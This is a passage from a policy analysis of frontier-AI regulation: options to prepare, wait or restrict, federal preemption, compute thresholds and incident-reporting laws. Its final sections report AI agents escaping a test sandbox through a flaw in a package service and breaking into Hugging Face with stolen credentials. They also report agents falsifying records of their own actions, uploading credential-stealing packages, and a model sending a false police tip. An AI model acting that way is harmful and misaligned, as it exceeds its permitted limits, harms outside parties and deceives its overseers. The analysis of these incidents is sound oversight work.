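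| Governments lose track of new chips | Difficult | Slow it by keeping chip production concentrated |
| Someone defeats chip monitoring | Reversible | Make it harder by funding better devices |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible | Make it less likely through early information-sharing |
| Violators face no credible threat | Reversible | Little before leaders are worried |
| Developers train across small sites | Difficult | Detect some cases |
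| Society depends on AI | Difficult | Little, beyond planning to spare existing models |
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Little that is specific to AI |
| Power spreads to more states, or war breaks out | Difficult | Little, beyond diplomacy |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Give warning through capability reports |
| Someone publishes or steals its weights | Almost impossible | Make theft harder and warn of domestic releases |
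| A dangerous model spreads by itself | Almost impossible | Give warning |
| Algorithms improve | Almost impossible | Almost nothing |
| A new method or longer running defeats the limit | Almost impossible | Almost nothing |
| Research limits fail | Difficult | Little before the limits exist |

Modest measures help most with chips and inspections, where a government could often repair the damage later with some difficulty. They do little about the five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Warning is still useful, but only if the government has the power to act on it and has jurisdiction over the developer. For example, a British or American rule would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

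Some of Barnett's proposals are less modest than he suggests. He would discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. That would make the chips easier to find, but it would already restrict who can own them.

### Acting before the deadline is visible

Barnett argues that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signs.

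The claim is more convincing for models than for chips. Analysts can roughly track chip ownership and the size of distributed training runs, and a government could decide in advance what level would worry it. But a developer might learn what its model can do only after training it, when no one can reliably delete it anymore.

But not knowing the deadline isn't enough to justify acting now. Preparation is wasted if the deadline has already passed, and waiting does little harm if it is decades away. A government that delays for a year saves that year's spending but may lose the option. Suppose the option is worth 15. If keeping it for a year costs 1, delay is a mistake when the chance of losing it that year is above about 7%. If keeping it costs 10, the chance has to be above about 67%. Barnett's argument therefore supports cheap measures much better than expensive ones. He calls the costs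 of his proposals relatively small but does not estimate them.

A better reason to start early is that a tracking system or a testing office may take years to build, while open-weight models have recently been only months behind the frontier.

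## Whether to prepare, to wait or to restrict now

In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should start building the capacity to restrict frontier AI now but hold off on restrictions. The essay recommends gathering information, hiring experts, testing models and protecting model weights from theft. Given the same uncertainty, some other writers want governments to wait for evidence before passing AI rules, while others want limits on frontier AI now because the evidence may come too late.

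### The argument for preparing

Winter and Bullock rely on four premises. The first is that within ten years someone may well develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They don't defend this premise because they consider doing so beyond the scope of the essay. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) replies to readers who suspect hype that even a small chance is enough. But a small chance justifies less spending than a large one, and Winter and Bullock accept that most of their proposed policies would be redundant if AI progress stalled.

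The second premise is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how society should respond. Supporters of "anticipatory governance" think regulators can foresee enough to write good rules in advance. Winter and Bullock answer that governments have a poor record of doing so. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock admit that their own plan depends on predictions, but broad ones, for example that transformative AI would have military uses.

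Those military uses lead to the third premise, that some government oversight is inevitable. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer would rely on existing law and voluntary standards. They can point to nuclear power. The essay concedes that regulation kept this clean source of energy expensive and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. In their view, people who oppose all AI regulation usually assume that AI will never become that powerful.

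Events soon supported the third premise. Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something* how the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

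The episode also shows that a government can stop a model without much preparation, at least when the developer is a domestic company that obeys. The government already had this option, but preparation would have made the restriction fairer and better aimed, so using it would have had fewer drawbacks.

The fourth premise is that capacity takes years to build, because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and pass suitable laws. Winter and Bullock don't estimate how many years. One objection is that governments could leave most of the work to private regulators, as Dean Ball and, separately, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed. The reply is that both schemes still need a capable public office to license the private regulators, and that only a government can compel a company that refuses to cooperate.

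The best evidence for the fourth premise concerns legislation. According to the essay, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. An agency with enough money and authority can hire a team of testers in a year or so, but Congress may take much longer to provide that money and authority.

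### How much spending a 5% chance can justify

Winter and Bullock make the much stronger claim that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, they say, a 5% chance of helping would justify it a thousand times over. Clark quotes a softer wording, "an extraordinary amount", in *Import AI 456*, but the reasoning is the same.

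Whether a 5% chance of helping justifies a measure depends on how much the measure would help. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would give the US testing centre CAISI $100 million a year. With a 5% chance of helping, the help would have to be worth $2 billion for a year's funding to break even, and $2 trillion to repay the cost a thousand times over.

The essay claims only "some positive impact", which could be far smaller. Suppose a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and that spending the $100 million has a 5% chance of raising the probability of a good one by 1 in 100,000. That increase would be worth $1 billion, so a 5% chance of it is worth $50 million, and the government would lose half its money on average even with stakes this large.

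The spending might also do harm. A 1% chance of a loss five times as large as the gain would cancel a 5% chance of the gain. This remains true at higher stakes, because they increase the loss as well as the gain. Winter and Bullock limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and they leave out wider emergency powers because governments might abuse them. But people often disagree about whether a measure meets that test. Clark, who works at Anthropic and agrees with all the recommendations, doubts that mild powers stay mild under a determined government.

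Staff are a tighter limit than money. The essay reports that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude and that both the US and the EU struggle to fill AI posts. Suppose an agency has ten people who can test a frontier model, and must assign them all to one of two projects. One has a 5% chance of producing a given benefit and the other a 10% chance of producing the same benefit. Both would pass Winter and Bullock's test, but choosing the first would give up half the expected benefit. If the agency hired those people from a developer's safety team, it would also have to count the loss of their work there.

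None of this counts against a modest budget. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the June draft, treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes at least $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). At a 5% chance of success, the $100 million for CAISI would pay for itself if success meant preventing two incidents that each caused $1 billion in damage. That is a reasonable case for funding CAISI without relying on the claim about almost unlimited spending.

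### The case for waiting

Will Rinehart's essay for AEI argues that the lag between technology and law, a common complaint, is often useful. A regulator who can pass a rule now or later holds an option, much like a firm that can delay an investment. The benefits of passing the rule now therefore have to outweigh the lost chance to write a better one later, as well as its other drawbacks.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) add in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that early rules are hard to remove. Companies reorganise around a new statute, and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping it. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants are now common across the country.

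Winter and Bullock also cite California's SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. That figure covers only one run, so it understates the model's total cost, but a fixed cost threshold would still have become outdated quickly.

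Some AI laws are easier to undo. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that lawsuits from the company xAI and the US Justice Department were pending at the time, but no court had ruled on them. Federal statutes are probably harder to undo, since Congress passes so few.

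Those who would wait still want AI to be subject to law. AEI counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI. Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. Courts can apply old principles about negligence, defective products and defamation to AI without a new statute, and lawsuits bring out facts that no legislator could have predicted.

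This works well for frequent, limited harms, such as self-driving car crashes, because after a few cases courts and companies know what reasonable care requires. It works badly for a harm that might be enormous the first time it happens. Dickinson and Frazier partly allow for this by accepting narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates truly new risks to whole systems.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) offers the most developed model of waiting in its comments to the White House science office. It recommends "strategic forbearance", or applying existing laws and collecting evidence before writing detailed rules. It cites as precedent a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting rules to protect passengers unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches, investigated accidents and protected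 the general public, and operators had to disclose their safety records to passengers.

The spaceflight law therefore combined waiting with a good deal of preparation. An agency already had staff, information and the power to issue licenses, and a serious accident would have allowed it to write rules. The comparison with AI is weaker on harm, because a rocket crash mostly kills people who accepted the risk in writing, whereas a dangerous model could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Deferral can also outlast its purpose. Congress set the ban to end in 2012 and has since extended it several times.

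As in Traeger's example, waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime, so a government that waits has to find out what models can do. Supporters of waiting seem to recognise this. AEI says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and Dickinson and Frazier want legislators to develop expertise before they add duties. They warn that officials who can't evaluate the audits and disclosures they demand will get paperwork that only looks like oversight.

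Waiting and preparing conflict very little over staff, research and voluntary government testing. They conflict over rules that bind developers, such as a duty to pass an audit or obtain a licence. Compulsory disclosure falls in between. Winter and Bullock regard state transparency laws in California and New York as a sensible, light burden, while Dickinson and Frazier criticise New York's bill for relying on a computing-power threshold that many more models will soon pass. An expiry date would meet part of that objection, because legislators would have to show that the rule was useful before renewing it.

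AEI also identifies a drawback that *Radical Optionality* overlooks. A regulator's freedom to act later creates uncertainty for companies, some of which would rather have a clear federal law. Winter and Bullock mainly count their plan's cost to taxpayers. But if a government openly builds the capacity to halt training, investors may hold back even if it never uses that capacity. The government could reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance what would trigger a restriction.

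### The case for restricting now

Barnett and Scher of MIRI state the opposite view most clearly. If catastrophe is as likely as they think, and governments recognise a point of no return only after passing it, a government that prepares and then waits for clear evidence may never use what it has built.

The worked example from the test of measures shows how much depends on that last possibility. With the same net cost of 9 for preparing, prepared cost to use of 200 and harm of 1,000, a government that prepares can expect to lose

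9 + p × [u × 200 + (1 − u) × 1,000]

At the original odds, a 10% chance of danger (p) and a 50% chance that a later government acts when it should (u), that comes to 69. A government that simply waits can expect to lose 75. Now suppose that restricting today would also cost 200 and would prevent all of the harm. Restricting is then by far the worst choice at those odds, but it becomes the best one if the danger is likely enough:

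| Chance that a later government acts when it should | Chance of danger above which restricting now is best |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 96% |

The figures are invented, and they make restricting now look better than it should, because restricting without preparation would cost more than they assume. If restricting today cost 500, the threshold in the second row would rise from 32% to 82%. The pattern still matters. Someone who trusts later governments to act in time should prefer preparation even if the danger is very likely, while someone who expects them to hesitate, or to learn the truth too late, has reason to restrict now even if the danger is much less likely.

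Modest measures may also displace sufficient ones. Legislators who have passed a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI, and the law itself may rule out stronger measures. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend work on a dangerous model for 90 days at a time, but the Office of Rep. Trahan describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted a lasting limit on training for that reason would probably have to go back to Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

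Winter and Bullock argue against restricting AI now. They reject any rule that would ban a technology until its developers prove it safe, because such a rule doesn't account for the harm that regulation can do. Some scholars argue that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits could be just as large, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also expect authoritarian states to continue the research if democracies stop. Where evidence is lacking, they rely on a rough heuristic that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

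The reply about infinite losses is sound, but it also undermines their own claim about almost unlimited spending, which relies on stakes so large that ordinary costs hardly matter. The reply about authoritarian states counts against a restriction by democracies alone, but MIRI proposes an agreement that would include China. The historical record provides little evidence about extinction, because it could not include a technology that had caused it.

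Winter and Bullock's last argument is that neither an international treaty against frontier AI nor a moratorium on building data centres has a realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. Bullock repeats that, for these people, radical optionality doesn't go far enough but is still better than the status quo. That is probably right as long as preparation doesn't displace anything stronger, a risk they don't examine.

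What is politically possible can also change quickly. Within two months of the essay's publication, the Commerce Department had forced a leading model off the market, and Bullock noted that senior officials were considering compulsory licensing before release. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have this blocking power. These actions and proposals go well beyond transparency rules, though none amounts to a treaty or a moratorium.

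The two camps also agree on much of the early work, despite their different conclusions. Barnett and Scher's preferred plan starts with building the technical and legal means to restrict AI, which they call an "off switch", and moves to a halt later. A government could start much of that work without deciding whether it will ever want a halt.

### Federal preemption of state AI laws

A legislature can also remove options on purpose, for example through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2025, a budget bill in the US Congress contained a moratorium that would essentially have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI, broadly defined, for ten years. The final version shortened this to five years, exempted some laws that apply to everyone, and covered only states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate removed it by 99 votes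 to 1.

Winter and Bullock think the federal government should eventually regulate frontier AI, because only it can build the necessary capacity. They don't oppose preemption in principle, but they object to the moratorium because it would have replaced state laws with nothing. Congress passes so few laws that it would have been unlikely to repeal the moratorium or fill the gap. If Congress waits instead, it can still preempt any state law that turns out to be harmful.

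The argument for the value of waiting also applies to preemption, yet some who use it against AI rules support early preemption. ICLE asks Congress to override state laws on the design, development and training of AI models, even though such a statute would be an early rule that is hard to reverse. It argues that developers can't train a different model for each state, so one state's mistake can bind the whole country. It also cites an estimate that conflicting state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years.

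California's national reach does let it impose a mistaken rule on every American user, but it also lets the state impose a useful one when Congress fails to act. The privacy estimate is weak evidence about frontier AI, where the burden so far is small. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the main California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical.

The states would still be a weak substitute for a federal regulator. Illinois will require audits of AI developers, for example, but Bullock points out that its law gives officials no explicit power to set detailed standards, and that the developers will choose and pay their auditors. Losing such a law would matter less if Congress replaced it with a better one.

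Supporters of preemption tried again after the 2025 vote. In November, a letter from the Office of Sen. Markey (2025) urged Democrats to oppose a similar provision in the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override parts of state AI laws such as Colorado's. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

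By the end of November 2026 none of these attempts had produced a statute. The proposals in Congress had changed a good deal, however, and they now offered something in exchange:

| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all AI-specific laws, for ten years (later five) | Essentially nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Transparency, incident reports, audits and funding for CAISI |
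| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Duties on the same three subjects, plus emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | A national minimum |

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Nobody could tell which laws "specifically regulate" development, since no earlier preemption statute had used that phrase. Bullock would accept a one-to-one exchange, with federal audits replacing state audits and federal reports replacing state reports. The conservative Republican Chip Roy also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls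 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Three years is a short time for a statute, but by the time states got their powers back, better algorithms might have made limits on large training runs much less useful.

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to a one-to-one exchange. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the Act's targets and says that states could still regulate the use of AI and protect minors. The wording also appears to let a state require a licence for training, since a licence is not a transparency rule, an audit or an incident report, though a court might disagree.

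Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, wants to leave the states more power. On November 19 she proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. That would preserve the option of stricter state rules while setting a minimum for the whole country. But companies would still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might demand faster incident reports but fewer audits, and the courts could take years to settle whether its law protected people more than the federal one.

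## Reporting of computing power, models and incidents

The state laws that Congress may override consist mostly of duties to publish or file information. These duties cost little to meet, and legislatures have passed them more readily than stronger measures. But American law now requires frontier developers to report on the risks of their models and on serious accidents, and very little about the computing power they use.

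### How a compute report works

A developer can estimate the training compute of most current models by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses on each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in the training data, then multiplying by six. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer knows the parameter and token counts before training starts, so it can report the estimate in advance.

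Officials can check the computation a developer reports against its hardware. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 30,000 chips reach 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. If a developer used those chips for that long and reported half as much computation, officials would have reason to question the report.

A reporting law also has to set the threshold above which a developer must report, and specify what the developer files, with which office and how often.

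### The abandoned federal rule

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024. Every quarter, a company that was doing such training, or expected to within six months, would notify the bureau by email. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, including the results of safety tests and the steps it took to protect its model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bureau abandoned the rule.

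*Radical Optionality* describes the total burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. That leaves out the questionnaire, which is most of the work. Five may also be too few, because the rule would have covered owners of large clusters who trained no frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the basic idea but suggested changes to what they would report and how often.

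If 15 companies each spent 1,000 hours of staff time on every quarterly report, at $150 an hour, the total would be $9 million a year. This deliberately high estimate is far more than the cost of 20 emails, but tiny beside the industry's capital spending. Winter and Bullock are right that the burden is light, although they understate the work.

The rule's collapse shows how easily a government can lose a reporting system that depends on an executive order. Some conservatives objected to the use of the Defense Production Act, and a new president could end the system by revoking the order, which is easier than repealing a statute.

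### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed that state's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law also deals with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

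The EU AI Act applies extra duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for frontier models. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A Code of Practice sets out the duties in more detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
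|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations |
| Routine filings | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, plus registration every two years | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; safety reports on models |
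| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California and New York use training compute to decide which developers must report, but neither statute lists compute among the things to be reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework for managing that risk. Officials do not learn the size of the training run from any of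 this, and they may receive all of it only on the day of release.

A developer never has to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. The state learns about such models from the quarterly summaries that developers send to its Office of Emergency Services. But the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chose to make, so one that assesses its models less thoroughly has less to report.

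New York could close part of the gap without another statute by asking developers to report training compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from operating in the state until they file a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and three contact people, but the new office inside the Department of Financial Services can ask for more. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also notes that the office has broad power to write rules and add reporting requirements. The developers pay the office's running costs, so they bear most of the cost of keeping this measure. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened.

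The EU comes closest to truly requiring developers to report computing power. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Regulators may therefore hear about a large training run before it ends. They can also ask for technical documentation that includes the computing power used.

Both American laws are weak on small companies. They require every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. But the penalty clause in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law kept by the AI law database AGORA, applies only to large frontier developers, and New York's clause has the same limit. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a frontier model, hide an accident and owe no fine under these clauses.

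### How fixed thresholds age

The $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would not have covered DeepSeek's model, and neither would a threshold based on compute. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

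Better algorithms will keep bringing capable models below any fixed computing threshold. Suppose a worrying capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today, five times the American threshold. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold efficiency gain each year, developers could reach that capability without crossing the threshold after about 18 months. With a tenfold annual gain, the wait would be about eight months, and with a 60-fold gain, about five months.

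As models come to need less computing power, a fixed threshold stays more useful for reporting than for a ban. The first model with a dangerous new ability will probably come from a company that uses far more computing power than its rivals, so the threshold can still catch it. Later models with the same ability may fall below the threshold, but by then the ability will surprise nobody. A ban on training above the same threshold would not stop those later models. Governments that later want to restrict training should therefore not assume that a threshold that still works for reporting will also work for limits.

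Even a reporting duty might miss the first dangerous model if it applies only above a training-compute threshold. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), public information does not show whether the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage in a July 2026 security breach took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. LawAI recommends applying the duty to developers instead, so that any company that has trained one frontier model would report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models. That removes the incentive to keep a model just under the threshold, but someone still has to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

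Winter and Bullock would let a regulator write the definition and update it, much as an early version of SB 1047 did. Legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would never reach them. An updatable definition gives companies no such assurance about who has to comply. It also takes some control from voters, because unelected officials can extend the law to new companies. Winter and Bullock accept this drawback and suggest narrow delegation and close oversight by elected politicians.

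Their answer is good enough for a reporting duty, where the worst result of a badly drawn definition is some unnecessary paperwork. It is less convincing if a later law reuses the definition. Suppose the legislature lets an office decide which models are "frontier models" for reporting, and some years later bans the training of frontier models without a licence. The office would then decide who needs a licence, although nobody had that in mind when the legislature delegated the definition. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the delegation to reporting.

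California chose a slower arrangement. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. This keeps elected politicians in charge, but if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the threshold could lose much of its meaning between reviews.

The EU's AI Act allows more flexibility about which models count as having systemic risk. But *Radical Optionality* points out that the Act fixes its focus on models rather than the companies that make them. Developers often cannot tell whether a modified model counts as a new model, with a full set of duties, or as a new version of the old one.

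### What counts as an incident

Incident reports tell a government about dangers that no threshold can predict. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such risks by events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
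- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

New York's list is the same as California's. A report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The California office must review the report but has no power under SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

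These definitions mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm. If a foreign state stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer might not have to report it to California until someone got hurt. A government that wanted to restrict the use of that model would need to know about the theft on the first day.

The EU duty is to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains why the meaning of that phrase is so uncertain. Legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but did not rewrite the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

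- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading, a model could break into a company's computers and steal its data without it counting as a serious incident.

To address this, the Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. Under the Code, developers should submit a first report within two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer, so most developers have good reason to follow its interpretation.

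### OpenAI's escaped agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, a closed computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the company's account. The only way out of the sandbox was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in it, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

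About 1,200 agents (copies of the models acting on their own) took part in the incident, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some falsified records of their actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to California, because nobody was hurt, the damage was not catastrophic and the law excludes this kind of evaluation. The last reason is weaker, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Falsified records look a lot like deception to get around monitoring, so OpenAI might have had to report the behaviour if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI objects that no developer can confidently judge whether that condition is met, so the company can decide in its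 own favour whether it must report.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would have raised the same question.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but whether it had to is debatable. Hugging Face suffered no physical damage, so the case for a duty to report depends on the Commission's view that cybersecurity breaches count as reportable incidents, including those in which the model is the attacker. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on July 9, after the incident had begun and before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had escaped alone, OpenAI might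 not have had to report the incident to anyone.

Two earlier incidents suggest that developers do read the duty narrowly. In May, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a package library for the programming language Ruby, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the RubyGems attack promptly, regulators would have learned, about two months before the Hugging Face breach, that its agents could attack outsiders. European reports are also useful to the US government, which has few of its own, because the EU can pass some of the information to American officials.

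By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures. At an event that month, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting and a power to investigate to be in place before the next major incident.

### A false tip to the police

The other case did almost no damage. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which also described unintended actions on other real websites. Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

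None of the three laws appears to have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and filling in a public web form is not a theft of weights or a catastrophe, nor does it obviously deceive the developer. The incident does not fit the EU definition either, since the tip, which ended up in spam, did no serious harm, and sending it did not involve breaking into the site. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not have passed the compute threshold.

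A stricter deadline would not have fixed the delay. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A company that takes two months to notice what its model did is therefore not late under either law. LawAI recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and this case is a good reason to adopt one.

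Developers could report minor incidents in quarterly batches and report quickly only when a model escapes its controls, attacks an outside system or has its weights stolen. Requiring an urgent report every time a model submits a web form by mistake would be excessive, and if developers had to file thousands of these reports, officials would have trouble spotting the few that mattered. But when a model acts on a real police website without anyone intending it to, the incident is worth knowing about even if the result is harmless.

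LawAI's proposals for California come close to this. Developers would report those three kinds of event whether or not anyone suffered harm, along with near misses and anything else they considered important for public safety. The state could compel records and testimony. It could also warn other developers with the same weakness, which SB 53 does not let it do. The governor has already ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

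States could also learn more from one another's reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

Wider reporting makes leaks more damaging, since a detailed report of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws for this reason. Developers might also hide incidents that could cost them money. Aviation regulators address this problem by shielding people from sanctions when they report incidents. LawAI suggests a milder approach, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report everything as acting in good faith.

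### Employees who report risks

Employees can tell a government what their company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for warning the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

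The protection covers danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those below 10²⁶ operations, but it applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of legal violations and so may not help if the company has done something dangerous but legal.

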